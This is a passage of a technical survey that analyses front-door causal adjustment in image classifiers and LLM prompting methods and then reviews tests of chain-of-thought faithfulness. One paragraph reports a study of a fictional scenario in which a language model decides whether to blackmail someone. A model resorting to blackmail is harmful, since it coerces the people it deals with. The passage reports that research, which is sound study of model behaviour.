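The network still outputs a number for the missing combinations, but that number depends on its architecture and on what it learned from the combinations that do occur. Even if the designer assumes that m and x' make separate, additive contributions, the extrapolation can still be wrong, because the contribution of x' could absorb everything that m contributes. The designer therefore also has to limit what the network can learn from x'.

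Computed features are always available as a mediator, and they make two of the three front-door conditions easy to defend. With fixed weights, a hidden factor can change the features only by changing the input, so no backdoor path leads from the input to the features. *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning* (2021) assumes this in its diagram, where the input and the feature have no common cause. Every backdoor path from the features to the outcome must also pass through the input, so adjusting for the input blocks it.

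Some papers draw diagrams that contradict this. Yang and colleagues draw an arrow from the confounder to the detected objects, because common knowledge determines which kinds of objects the detector can report. If those objects are the mediator, this arrow, taken literally, breaks the second condition. A reasonable defence is that the detector's list of object types is the same for every photograph and so cannot create an association between photographs and labels. *Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering* (2022) also includes a backdoor path in which the confounder points to the mediator.

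The remaining condition, that the mediator intercepts every directed path from input to outcome, is much harder to defend. That paper and *Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning* (2024) describe inserting a mediator between the input and the outcome. Inserting a layer into a network does not change how people produced the labels. An annotator who wrote "riding" did so before the network computed anything, so the network's features cannot have caused that label.

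If Y instead means the network's own output, the features carry the effect of the input, provided no connection skips them. But a fixed network computes its output from the input alone, so no hidden factor confounds the two and P(Y | do(X)) already equals P(Y | X). For the adjustment to make sense, a designer has to treat the features as a measurement of something in the world, such as the objects the annotator noticed, and then show that nothing else in the photograph influenced the annotator.

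The features may also contain the shortcut. If the features selected from a turtle photograph include the blue water, so does every term in the front-door sum, regardless of which other photographs supply x'. The adjustment cannot remove a shortcut contained in the mediator, so it works only if training has kept the shortcut out.

### Fine-tuning when the confounder is a whole dataset

The fine-tuning method of Yang, Huang and Wei uses parts of an image's features as the mediator, which avoids stratifying the pre-training dataset. One attention module averages over positions in the image to represent P(m | x). A second is supposed to represent the average over all inputs, but it uses the same image as the first and computes its weights from the similarities between feature channels, the separate measurements that the network makes at each position. The paper's notation reflects this change,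 because the derivation uses the overall frequency of each input while the implementation uses a frequency conditional on the current input.

The calculation uses no other image, so it lacks the step that separates front-door adjustment from ordinary prediction. The paper's theoretical argument concerns its additional penalty on information and does not need the front-door formula. The pre-training dataset influences the classifier's input only through the original features, so limiting how much information about those features reaches the classifier also limits the dataset's influence.

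Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 86.56% accuracy across eight image datasets. Adding a penalty that draws images of the same category closer together and another that strengthens features neglected in pre-training raised the average to 89.91%. Adding the front-door component and its information penalty then raised it to 89.99%, with accuracy rising on five datasets and falling on three, including one of skin lesions.

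The component helped more when there was less data. With 15% of the training images, it raised accuracy from 58.15% to 60.70% on birds and from 55.00% to 57.32% on cars. This could be because it removes misleading associations from pre-training, which may matter more when the new dataset is small. But limiting the information that reaches a classifier also reduces overfitting, which would produce the same pattern.

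### A design that tries to justify the formula

Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, arrive at the same formula by another route. They accept that images and labels alone cannot determine P(Y | do(X)) and set out the extra assumptions they need. Let S be the part of an image that people use to choose a label, such as a bird's shape, and let B be its local details, such as colours, textures and patches of water. They assume that:

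- every image divides into S and B, where B may share hidden causes with the label, but S depends directly on B and has no hidden causes in common with the label;
- the network's representation R preserves every difference in S;
- given R from one image and local details from another, the network predicts the label that people would give to the first image's S combined with the second image's B.

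Under the first assumption, the effect of the image on the label is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_b P(y | s, b) P(b).

This is backdoor adjustment with the local details as the confounder. The other two assumptions allow the network to supply s through R and b through a second image x', which gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_r P(r | x) Σ_x' P(y | r, x') P(x').

The result looks like the front-door formula, but Mao and colleagues say in a footnote that R is "not exactly a mediator", because it is a proxy for both the image and its causal part.

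Mao and colleagues designed the network to make the third assumption plausible. The second image reaches the classifier only as a bag of patches, which destroys most of the shape but preserves colour and texture. The part of the network that combines the patches with R is small. They argue that it will take the local details from the patches, where they are readily available, and use R mainly for the shape.

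During training, the second image comes from the same category as the first, so its colours and textures help predict the label. At test time, the method draws second images at random from all categories, so their patches give no information about the current image, and averages the resulting probabilities. Landeiro and Culotta's text classifier similarly learned the shortcut through a recorded gender variable during training, then removed that variable's influence by averaging. Causal Attention, by contrast, lets the second input depend on the current photograph at test time as well.

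For each test image, Mao and colleagues sampled R ten times and drew 256 second images for each sample. They also tested the same trained network with a single pass, which separates the benefit of averaging from the benefit of the design and training. In the digit and bird datasets, the background correlates with the category during training, and the tests change that correlation. The tests on drawings used features from SimCLR, a network pre-trained without labels.

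| Test | Ordinary training | New network, single pass | New network, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, familiar backgrounds | 99.5% | 97.4% | 82.9% |
| Coloured digits, changed backgrounds | 8.3% | 38.8% | 51.4% |
| Birds, hardest group | 52.0% | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| Art and cartoons | 37.8% | 35.7% | 38.3% |
| Sketches | 27.4% | 24.9% | 29.5% |

On the digits, averaging lowered accuracy by 14.5 points where the shortcut still worked and raised it by 12.6 points where the shortcut failed, as expected if averaging removes a confounder. Most of the improvement on digits and birds appeared with a single pass, so it came from the design and training. On drawings, a single pass did worse than ordinary training, and the method did better only after averaging. The gains there were small and probably overstated, because those datasets have no separate test set and Mao and colleagues reported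 the best validation accuracy.

Some of the overlap problem remains. If the local details fully determined the shape, each b would occur with only one s, and it would be impossible to estimate their effects separately. Discarding patch positions helps, because different shapes can share the same colours and textures. But training never pairs R with patches from another category, so the network has to extrapolate to most of the pairs it averages at test time.

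The assumptions can also be wrong for particular features or labels. RSC, a method that penalises reliance on the strongest features, did better than front-door adjustment on art and cartoons when the features came from two of three networks pre-trained on labelled images. Mao and colleagues suggest that the features from those two networks had lost some of the causal information, contrary to the second assumption. If colour or texture defines the category, as when separating ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, averaging over the patches discards information the classifier needs.

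## Front-door adjustment with a language model's written reasoning as the mediator

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes between the question and its answer. Because of that position, and because anyone who uses the model can read it, it is an obvious candidate for a mediator. *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the mediator in a front-door method that works through prompts alone, without retraining the model. Later papers have adapted this method or compared their own with it.

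Front-door adjustment is practical here because it does not require measuring U, the patterns in the training text that link certain wordings to certain answers and so cause the bias. Backdoor adjustment would have to average over the values of U, and nobody can list all of these patterns. Zhang and colleagues' method also needs only the text that the model writes. Another family of methods estimates what the model would answer from a misleading cue alone and subtracts that from its prediction, but this requires output probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

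Sampling also solves part of the overlap problem that image networks have. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one question can lead to many different chains of reasoning. But a question about somebody's husband will never lead to a chain about the price of jewellery, and the front-door formula requires the answer for such pairs of question and chain too.

The method assumes that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. It also assumes that the training text does not bias the reasoning itself. Zhang and colleagues leave out the arrow from the training text to the reasoning to keep the diagram simple.

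### Causal Prompting step by step

With R for the chain of thought and A for the model's answer, the front-door formula is

P(A | do(X)) = Σ_r P(r | X) Σ_x' P(A | r, x') P(x').

The input X is the whole prompt, which contains the question and a few demonstrations, meaning worked examples. Causal Prompting estimates the two parts of the formula as follows:

1. The model receives the question with demonstrations of similar questions (four in mathematics) and writes 40 chains of thought.
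2. A smaller network, BERT, converts each chain into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into 8 groups. The chain nearest the centre of each group represents it, and the group's share of the 40 chains is the estimate of P(r | X).
3. For each representative chain, the method searches a training set for examples whose incorrect reasoning resembles that chain. Each example also includes correct reasoning. The model receives these examples, the question and the representative chain, along with an instruction to improve the reasoning. It does this 10 times, and the share of each answer among the 10 is the estimate of P(A | do(r)).
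4. To score an answer, the method multiplies its share within each group by the group's size and adds up the results. The answer with the highest score wins.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate BERT for each language model and task to place a chain close to its paraphrase and far from other chains. They mainly compare their method with self-consistency, which takes the majority answer among the original 40 chains.

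### Two questions in detail

In one of their examples, a merchant can buy jewellery worth $5,000, which should rise by 2.5% in a month, or gadgets worth $8,000, which should rise by 1.2%. The jewellery gives the larger profit, $125. Of the 40 chains, 19 answered $96 and 18 answered $125, so self-consistency gave the wrong answer. The chains that went wrong usually calculated both profits correctly but then chose the gadgets because their final value was higher.

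Causal Prompting gave $125 a score of 0.755 and $96 a score of 0.17. From the published details, the grouping, rather than the new answers, seems to have corrected the error. Six of the eight representative chains had already answered $125, and their groups contained 33 of the 40 chains. At least 12 of the chains that answered $96 must therefore have been in groups whose representative answered $125. A vote weighted by group size would have chosen $125 without any new answers. If the representative chains had been the mistaken ones, the same grouping would have strengthened the error.

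The other example asks for the husband of the prominent Walton family member who died after John Walton's death in 2005. She was Helen Walton, so the correct answer is Sam Walton. Self-consistency chose "John" with 13 votes, while Sam Walton received 12 and "John Walton" 9. Causal Prompting chose Sam Walton with a score of 0.32, ahead of "John Walton" with 0.29 and "John" with 0.19. But "John" and "John Walton" are the same man, with a combined score of 0.485, so Causal Prompting was right only because it counted the two names as separate answers.

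### Results on models from 2023 and 2024

The tests used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 billion, and GPT-3.5. Current models are far more capable, so the results are mainly of historical interest. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems, though Zhang and colleagues used only the algebra ones. HotpotQA and MuSiQue require a model to combine facts from several passages, and their scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer. Each cell gives the score for self-consistency before the arrow and for Causal Prompting after it.

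| Task | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.9 → 36.5 | 82.4 → 88.0 | 80.2 → 85.4 |
| MATH, algebra | 6.3 → 8.8 | 56.6 → 62.8 | 58.4 → 70.2 |
| HotpotQA | 49.3 → 52.2 | 52.7 → 58.5 | 41.6 → 58.2 |
| MuSiQue | 31.2 → 34.7 | 41.4 → 48.1 | 46.3 → 50.1 |
| Sentiment | 53.7 → 67.6 | 75.9 → 79.1 | 74.6 → 80.1 |
| Inference | 33.6 → 50.8 | 65.2 → 68.0 | 66.9 → 71.9 |
| Fact checking | 72.2 → 81.1 | 83.9 → 86.7 | 82.7 → 86.5 |

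Scores rose in every case, but some of the largest gains may have little to do with bias. In the inference task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Llama 2 started at 33.6%, about what random guessing would give, so its improvement may simply mean that it began to do the task.

GPT-3.5's HotpotQA result is also odd. Its starting score was lower than Llama 2's, although Llama 2 is a much weaker model, and with a single chain it scored only 11.7%. The scoring program looked for the words after "answer is". The prompt for the new answers asked for this wording, but the instruction for the original chains did not. Part of the 16.6-point gain may therefore come from putting answers in a format the program could read.

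The last three tasks each combine an ordinary test set with an adversarial one, altered so that shortcuts fail. In the sentiment task, a model judges a reviewer's opinion of one aspect of a product. The adversarial versions reverse the opinion of that aspect, reverse the opinion of other aspects, or add new aspects with the opposite opinion. A model that responds to the overall tone of the review will often get these wrong.

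Llama 3's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.7% on the adversarial reviews and fell slightly on the original reviews, from 80.6% to 79.8%. Llama 2's accuracy likewise rose from 42.6% to 64.7% on the adversarial reviews and fell from 75.2% to 73.0% on the original ones. Removing a useful shortcut should have this effect, and these results are the paper's best evidence that the method reduces bias. All the demonstrations came from the original data, so none of them showed the adversarial changes.

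The other tasks do not show this pattern. On fact checking, GPT-3.5 gained 3.6 points on the original data and 3.9 on the adversarial data. Such similar gains suggest that accuracy improved generally, which could have many causes.

### Extra answers, corrected examples and a tuned threshold

Causal Prompting generates 120 responses to each question, made up of 40 chains and 80 new answers, while self-consistency uses only the 40 chains. To account for this difference, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate comparison on Llama 3, in which they let self-consistency take up to 100 votes and measured the computing each method used. Causal Prompting was more accurate with the same amount of computing, and self-consistency improved little after a certain number of votes, so more sampling alone does not explain the gains.

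Even with equal computing, Causal Prompting gives the model more information. Both methods provide correct demonstrations, but only Causal Prompting also shows the model mistakes next to their corrections and lets it revise a draft. The mathematics datasets included the correct reasoning. For the other tasks, when the model got a training question wrong, Zhang and colleagues gave it the right answer and asked it to write reasoning that led to it. Learning from corrected mistakes could improve accuracy even without causal adjustment.

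The main results also depend on a threshold. The method starts the front-door steps only if the majority answer's share of the 40 votes is below this threshold, and otherwise it keeps the majority answer. Zhang and colleagues report each result at the threshold that worked best for that model and dataset, which ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, and they do not mention choosing it on separate data. A threshold of zero always returns the self-consistency answer, so a search that includes zero can never score worse than self-consistency on the same questions.

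This matters less for Llama 3's results on mathematics and multi-passage questions, where the best threshold was 1.0. On the sentiment, inference and fact-checking tasks, accuracy dropped sharply when every question went through the front-door steps. Zhang and colleagues explain that the incorrect and correct reasoning in the demonstrations usually lead to opposite labels, which encourages the model to change correct answers.

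Their ablations on Llama 3 help to separate the parts of the method:

| Version | GSM8K | MATH, algebra | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 82.4 | 56.6 | 52.7 | 41.4 |
| Complete method | 88.0 | 62.8 | 58.5 | 48.1 |
| Random examples for the new answers | 86.1 | 53.0 | 56.9 | 47.4 |
| Eight random chains, no clustering | 84.5 | 56.7 | 56.4 | 47.1 |
| Clusters with equal weights | 81.4 | 45.1 | 55.1 | 41.3 |

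Giving all the clusters equal weight hurt performance the most. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence for the front-door estimate, but a simpler explanation is that equal weights give very small clusters too much influence. In the jewellery example, three of the eight clusters contained only one chain each. With equal weights, each of these chains has as much influence as a cluster of 15, which any sensible voting method would avoid.

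Eight chains drawn at random from the 40 provide a better comparison because they are also a fair sample from P(r | X), with common kinds of reasoning appearing more often. With these chains, the revision step alone produced most of the gain on MuSiQue and HotpotQA but almost none on MATH. Clustering added 3.5 points on GSM8K and 6.1 on MATH. The front-door formula does not predict this gain, since both versions estimate the same P(r | X). Clustering may reduce the noise of a small sample, or the chains near the centre of a group may be more reliable than average.

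### What happens to the average over inputs

The inner part of the formula averages over other inputs x', weighting each by how common it is overall. Zhang and colleagues cannot fit a whole training set into a prompt, so they cite the NWGM approximation and keep only the examples most useful for improving the current chain. They use two examples for mathematics questions and one for multi-passage questions.

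Earlier uses of the NWGM computed an average and then put it through the network. Here, a search for similar examples replaces the average, which changes the weights from P(x') to something closer to P(x' | r), the frequency of each input among cases with similar reasoning.

In the smoking example, the same change would give smokers a weight of 0.9 among people with tar and 0.1 among people without it, instead of 0.5 in both groups. The calculation then returns the raw risks of disease with and without tar. The estimated effect of smoking rises from 0.32 to 0.47, so almost two thirds of the bias remains.

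Causal Prompting also departs from the formula by keeping the original question in every prompt. A full average over x' would replace the question as well as the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues change only the demonstrations, because changing the question would change its meaning. That is reasonable when the goal is to answer a particular question, but it means the calculation no longer averages over questions.

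The method does not hold the reasoning fixed either. Estimating P(A | do(r)) requires the model to answer from the chain r exactly as written, but the method prompts it to improve the chain first. In the Walton example, one representative chain concluded that the husband was John, but four of the ten new answers based on it were "Sam Walton".

The ablation tests the retrieval step by replacing similar examples with random ones. Random examples are closer to an average over P(x'), but they lowered accuracy on all four datasets. On MATH algebra, the score was 62.8 with similar examples and 53.0 with random ones, and the random version did worse than self-consistency. Zhang and colleagues conclude that relevant examples allow "a more accurate estimation" of P(A | do(r)).

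The experiment shows that similar examples help the model answer correctly, but not that they improve the causal estimate, because nobody knows the true value of P(A | do(r)) and accuracy does not measure it. Similar examples usually improve a language model's answers, as Zhang and colleagues note from earlier research, so the result needs no causal explanation. The result is not evidence against the front-door formula either, because one or two random examples are a very noisy substitute for an average over all inputs, and the question stayed the same throughout. The ablation also used only ordinary test sets, where removing a useful shortcut should not raise accuracy. Repeating it on the adversarial reviews would have been more informative.

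### Adding documents to the diagram

Many questions come with documents that contain the answer, such as encyclopedia articles found by a search engine. These documents influence the model's reasoning, and they may also influence the question, for instance if someone wrote the question from them. In that case, they are a common cause of the input and the mediator, which the ordinary front-door criterion does not allow.

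DeCoT, from 2024, is the earliest of these methods for language models. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as using the documents as an instrumental variable. DeCoT changes facts in the documents to estimate the average effect of a chain of thought on the answer, and accepts the chain if the effect is positive. For this to be valid, the documents must influence the answer only through the written reasoning, which is doubtful because the model can still read them when it writes its answer.

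Zhao and colleagues' own method, CFD-Prompting, uses the conditional front-door formula instead, with the documents E as the measured common cause. If Q is the question, the formula is

P(A | do(Q)) = Σ_e P(e) Σ_r P(r | Q, e) Σ_q' P(A | r, q', e) P(q' | e).

They then remove the last sum. Their reason is that the question stays fixed while the model reasons, so they treat it as a constant and not as a random variable. The formula they use is

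Σ_e P(e) Σ_r P(r | Q, e) P(A | r, Q, e).

This step wrongly treats Q, the question somebody sets, as the same thing as q', which ranges over all the questions in the population that go with these documents. The front-door calculation still includes the other questions when Q is fixed, just as it still includes non-smokers when we decide to study smokers.

### The result of dropping the sum

Without documents, the shortened formula uses the same question in both steps, which undoes front-door adjustment. P(r | Q) P(A | r, Q) is the probability of reasoning r and answer A together, given Q, so adding it up over all possible chains gives

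Σ_r P(r | Q) P(A | r, Q) = P(A | Q).

The shortened formula gives the ordinary prediction, with all of its bias. For smokers in the running example, it gives 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.78, the observed rate, instead of 0.66.

With documents, the same step inside each value of e gives

Σ_e P(e) Σ_r P(r | Q, e) P(A | r, Q, e) = Σ_e P(e) P(A | Q, e).

The right-hand side is backdoor adjustment for the documents alone. The reasoning no longer affects the result, and the bias from U remains. Zhao and colleagues introduced the mediator because U cannot be measured, and dropping the sum removes the only part of the formula that deals with U.

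Adjusting only for the measured cause may remove almost none of the bias. In the earlier example where age affects smoking and tar, the raw difference is 0.432, and the shortened formula, which adjusts only for age, gives 0.430. The full conditional formula recovers the true effect of 0.24. Adjusting for age removes the bias that comes from age, but it strengthens the association between smoking and the hidden trait, because smoking is a collider between age and the trait. In this example, the two changes nearly cancel.

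These results apply to the exact formulas. Researchers' procedures also use altered documents, clustering and similarity scores, so their output is not exactly P(A | Q) or the backdoor quantity. But any improvement over ordinary prediction must come from those additions, because the shortened formula does not provide one.

### What CFD-Prompting measures

CFD-Prompting first sorts 30 chains of thought into five clusters, each with a representative chain. The language model then names the five entities in the documents, such as people or places, that matter most to the question, and proposes a replacement for each. Replacing four of the five at a time produces five altered versions of the documents. The weight P(e) of each version comes from the relevance scores of the replaced entities, not from how often such documents occur.

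The model answers the question again several times with each altered version. Zhao and colleagues estimate P(r | Q, e) as the share of new chains that resemble the representative chain r. They replace P(A | r, Q, e) with the share of those similar chains whose answer differs from the original answer.

Suppose 8 of 10 new chains resemble r, and 6 of those 8 give a different answer. The estimate of P(A | r, Q, e) for the original answer should be 2/8, or 0.25, because only 2 of the 8 still give it. The method instead uses 6/8, or 0.75. If all 8 chains kept the original answer, the method would use 0 instead of 1.

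The score makes more sense as a test of whether the model reads the documents. In one of the paper's examples, the model must find the middle name of an actress in the musical *Hairspray*, who appears in the documents as Kerry Marie Butler. If someone changes her name in the documents, a model that reads them should change its answer, while a model that relies on memory may not. Even without front-door adjustment, preferring chains whose answers change could therefore reduce reliance on memorised associations, but it could also penalise a correct chain when the altered facts don't affect the answer.

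Zhao and colleagues tested the method on SciQ, a set of science questions, and on three sets whose questions require several documents: HotpotQA, WikiHop and MuSiQue. The table gives the average percentage of exact matches.

| Model | Self-consistency | DeCoT | Causal Prompting | CFD-Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.6 | 21.4 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.3 | 37.7 | 37.9 | 40.6 |
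| GPT-3.5 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 46.3 | 48.4 |

CFD-Prompting had the highest score on every dataset with every model, but its average lead over the best earlier method was only 1.4 to 2.7 points. When Zhao and colleagues chose the entities at random, Llama 3's average F1 score, which here gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 53.4 to 51.4, and choosing the least relevant entities lowered it to 49.8. This fits the view that the method works by checking whether the model uses the relevant facts.

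The table is also an independent test of Causal Prompting, which beat self-consistency by an average of only 0.7 to 1.6 points and did worse with Llama 3 on WikiHop. On HotpotQA with GPT-3.5, Zhang and colleagues had reported a gain of 16.6 points, but Zhao and colleagues found a gain of 0.1. Zhao's group had less reason to tune Causal Prompting because they were comparing it with their own method, but the difference supports the suspicion that the original gain came largely from answer formats.

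Zhao and colleagues also tested robustness with Llama 3 on SciQ. Adding irrelevant text to the documents lowered CFD-Prompting's score from 63.1 to 62.3 and self-consistency's from 60.9 to 56.7. Shuffling half the sentences lowered CFD-Prompting's score to 62.2 and self-consistency's to 58.6. CFD-Prompting is therefore less sensitive than self-consistency to noise in the documents. Neither change reverses a misleading association the model learned in training, so these tests do not measure how much confounding the method removes.

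### Shorter reasoning and a choice between formulas

*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACPS, a method meant to make the approach more efficient and extend it to more kinds of questions. ACPS replaces full chains of thought with short sketches made of equations or key words joined by arrows. A small classifier chooses the ordinary or conditional front-door formula for each question, based on the type of task and whether documents are provided.

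ACPS generates 9 sketches per question, sorts them into 4 groups and asks for 3 new answers per group, for a total of 21 responses, compared with 120 for Causal Prompting. The prompts for the new answers again contain similar examples with incorrect and correct reasoning.

Li and colleagues also treat the question as a constant and drop the average over questions. They keep the documents, e, fixed too, so the calculation does not average over them. Without the retrieved examples and the clustering, it reduces to P(A | Q, e), the model's ordinary prediction from the question and its documents. Their formula still includes P(e), but this factor is the same for every answer to a given question, so it does not affect which answer wins. The choice between the two front-door formulas therefore has no effect on the vote. The classifier can still matter, because it also selects the style of the sketches.

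The table shows results for two of their three models. Each cell gives the results for self-consistency, Causal Prompting and ACPS, in that order. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, StrategyQA tests multi-step reasoning, and Symmetric FEVER is the adversarial fact-checking set that Zhang and colleagues used.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 30.8 / 69.7 / 79.7 | 62.0 / 84.2 / 81.5 |
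| MATH | 42.1 / 46.7 / 46.8 | 46.3 / 48.4 / 48.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 57.1 / 60.1 / 63.6 | 67.3 / 78.0 / 74.9 |
| StrategyQA | 64.3 / 72.1 / 73.0 | 72.8 / 74.0 / 84.5 |
| HotpotQA | 40.9 / 55.0 / 56.7 | 54.7 / 57.1 / 61.3 |
| Symmetric FEVER | 53.0 / 63.6 / 65.2 | 54.6 / 77.1 / 79.5 |

ACPS did best on every benchmark with Llama 3.1. With GPT-3.5, Causal Prompting beat ACPS on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA and tied with it on MATH, so ACPS, the shorter method, does not always match the longer one.

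The comparison with self-consistency is hard to trust. Li and colleagues report 30.8% for self-consistency on GSM8K with Llama 3.1, below the 38.1% that the same model scored with a single chain. Zhang and colleagues had found 82.4% with Llama 3, an earlier model of the same size. For self-consistency with GPT-3.5, Li and colleagues report 62.0% on GSM8K and 54.6% on Symmetric FEVER, while Zhang and colleagues report 80.2% and 78.6%. The two groups' figures for Causal Prompting with GPT-3.5 are much closer. Differences in prompts, sampling or answer extraction could explain why Li and colleagues' scores are so low only for self-consistency.

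The MuSiQue results have a more basic problem. With GPT-3.5, ACPS has 77.0% exact matches but an F1 score of only 67.2. An exact match has a perfect F1 score, so the average F1 cannot be lower than the share of exact matches if both cover the same questions. At least one figure must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

The evidence that ACPS reduces computation is stronger. Its sketches usually had fewer than three steps, while full chains often had more than six on HotpotQA. When Li and colleagues gave both methods the same output length limit, ACPS was more accurate than Causal Prompting on HotpotQA and StrategyQA with GPT-3.5. Replacing the sketches with full chains raised the score on Symmetric FEVER from 79.5 to 83.2 and on MATH from 48.3 to 53.0, but slightly lowered it on GSM8K and HotpotQA.

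Li and colleagues repeated the test with random examples. On MATH, these lowered GPT-3.5's score by only 1.7 points, compared with the drop of almost 10 that Zhang and colleagues had found on algebra with Llama 3. The largest drop Li and colleagues found was 5.1 points, on Symmetric FEVER. Similar examples helped on every dataset in both studies, but by widely varying amounts.

All the accuracy figures for these three methods come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and GPT-3.5 was the strongest commercial model in each study. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) cites a later front-door prompting method for question answering, which Yang, Xu and colleagues presented in July 2026.

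### Sentences from the document as the mediator

In *Debiasing LLMs in Knowledge-Intensive Tasks via Information-Gain Guided Front-Door Adjustment*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) object that a biased model also writes biased reasoning. They use sentences from the document as the mediator instead. In one of their examples, GPT-4o-mini was asked when a political party took control of the US Senate. The document gave the right date, January 2015, but also mentioned a reform bill the Senate passed in 2010, and the model answered 2010.

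The IGFD method splits the question into simpler questions and each sentence of the document into simple statements. It then measures how much each statement raises the probability that a language model assigns to the words of each simple question. The prompt presents the highest-scoring sentences as the main material and the rest as additional material. Finally, the model writes several chains of thought, and IGFD selects the majority answer.

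Selecting sentences before the model starts to reason may well reduce distraction, but the procedure is not front-door adjustment. Miao and colleagues represent the average over inputs with an equally weighted average over the simpler questions, which are parts of the same question rather than other inputs from the population. In their mathematical argument for the choice of sentences, they also assume that the mediator reduces bias, which is what they need to prove.

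A sentence can score highly without containing the answer, because the score measures how well the sentence predicts the question. The 2010 distractor mentions the Senate and a reform bill, so it could also score well on a question about Congress and financial regulation. The calculation also needs the probabilities of individual words. If a commercial model doesn't provide them, a second, open model would have to do the scoring, and its biases could affect which sentences it selects.

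## Does the written reasoning carry the whole effect of the question?

Using a chain of thought as the mediator requires the question to influence the answer only through the written reasoning. *CASE* (2026), a method for making chains of thought more faithful, defines faithfulness as meeting this first front-door condition. A language model's design does not guarantee that the condition holds. The model computes each new word from all the text before it, including the question, so the answer can depend on the question directly as well as through the reasoning.

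This makes the condition testable. If somebody changes the question but keeps the reasoning word for word, the answer should not move.

### Changing the question and keeping the reasoning

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, ran this test on four models from 2023. They left the problem itself alone and changed the instruction around it, either by rewording it or by adding a misleading remark such as "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong answer. The model then had to answer from the reasoning it had written under the original instruction. In a second experiment they kept the instruction and corrupted the reasoning, replacing its numbers with random digits or negating the last third of its statements. GPT-3.5 had these accuracies:

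| Task | No change | Misleading remark, same reasoning | Same instruction, corrupted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of long numbers | 78.2% | 22.8% | 76.4% |
| Multiplication | 45.4% | 41.2% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 74.2% | 74.6% | 1.8% |
| ProofWriter (deduction) | 52.0% | 50.3% | 42.7% |
| FOLIO (deduction) | 58.8% | 56.3% | 49.5% |
| LogiQA (exam logic) | 48.0% | 43.3% | 44.0% |

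On GSM8K, the answer depended on the written reasoning and not on the remark. But on addition, the remark lowered the score by 55 points, while corrupting the reasoning made no significant difference. When GPT-3.5's own reasoning was incorrect, it still gave the correct sum more than 60% of the time.

A front-door calculation misses all of any direct effect, as it did when smoking also damaged the lungs without tar. For GPT-3.5, it would leave out 55 points of the remark's effect on addition, about 5 points on LogiQA and nothing measurable on GSM8K. The formula leaves out everything the question contributes directly, including facts the model needs as well as misleading remarks. Causal Prompting doesn't even get the benefit of excluding a misleading remark, because its prompts include the question, which keeps the direct route open.

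Bao and colleagues counted a model and task as a pure chain from question to reasoning to answer if only changes to the reasoning had a statistically significant effect. Four of 24 combinations qualified: GPT-3.5 on GSM8K and FOLIO, and GPT-4 on GSM8K and multiplication. Even four may be too many, because the test could miss effects on tasks with few questions. The remark lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on the 204 FOLIO questions, which was not significant, while a drop of 1.7 points on the 600 ProofWriter questions was. The problem itself also stayed the same throughout, so the test covers only part of the question's possible direct effect.

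### Editing the reasoning

Most other experiments change the reasoning instead. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and made it answer from what was left. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The accuracy gained from reasoning was a poor guide to how much the answers depended on it. Reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point, yet answers depended on the reasoning more in that task than in any other except AQuA.

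Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy over answering immediately, and rewording it barely changed accuracy. The benefit of reasoning therefore seems to come from its content rather than from extra computing time or information hidden in the exact wording. This supports methods that group chains by meaning.

If the model gives the same answer after the reasoning is removed, the question alone was enough to produce it. This doesn't prove that the model went directly from question to answer when the reasoning was present, since the direct route and the route through the reasoning may lead to the same answer.

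Lanham and colleagues also inserted a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model write the rest. This is a weaker test of the front-door condition because the model can correct the mistake in later sentences, which are also part of the mediator. When it does, the question still affects the answer through the reasoning, as the condition requires.

Experiments that insert sentences into a model's reasoning can also underestimate how much the reasoning matters, because a model may ignore a sentence it didn't write and still depend on its own reasoning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a fictional scenario in which a model decides whether to blackmail someone. The researchers inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail. Some were handwritten, and others came from repeatedly sampling the same model at that point in its reasoning. The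 handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. The model's own sentences also changed the final decision far more, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether.

In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), models filled in a structured set of intermediate findings and then gave an answer. The findings usually agreed with the answer, but the models did not reliably revise the answer when researchers edited the findings. Edits made correct answers wrong more reliably than they made wrong answers correct. So agreement between the reasoning and the answer is weak evidence that the reasoning produced the answer.

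Comparing answers with and without reasoning can also mislead if the model reasons in its supposedly direct answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent this. The most accurate of their 36 models gained 2.7 points from reasoning over a baseline where they only asked it to answer directly, and 16.0 points over one where they forced it to. A baseline that doesn't prevent reasoning can therefore make the reasoning look unnecessary when it is not. Lanham's group avoided this by supplying the opening words of the answer. The problem is harder to avoid with today's flagship models, which no longer let users switch reasoning off.

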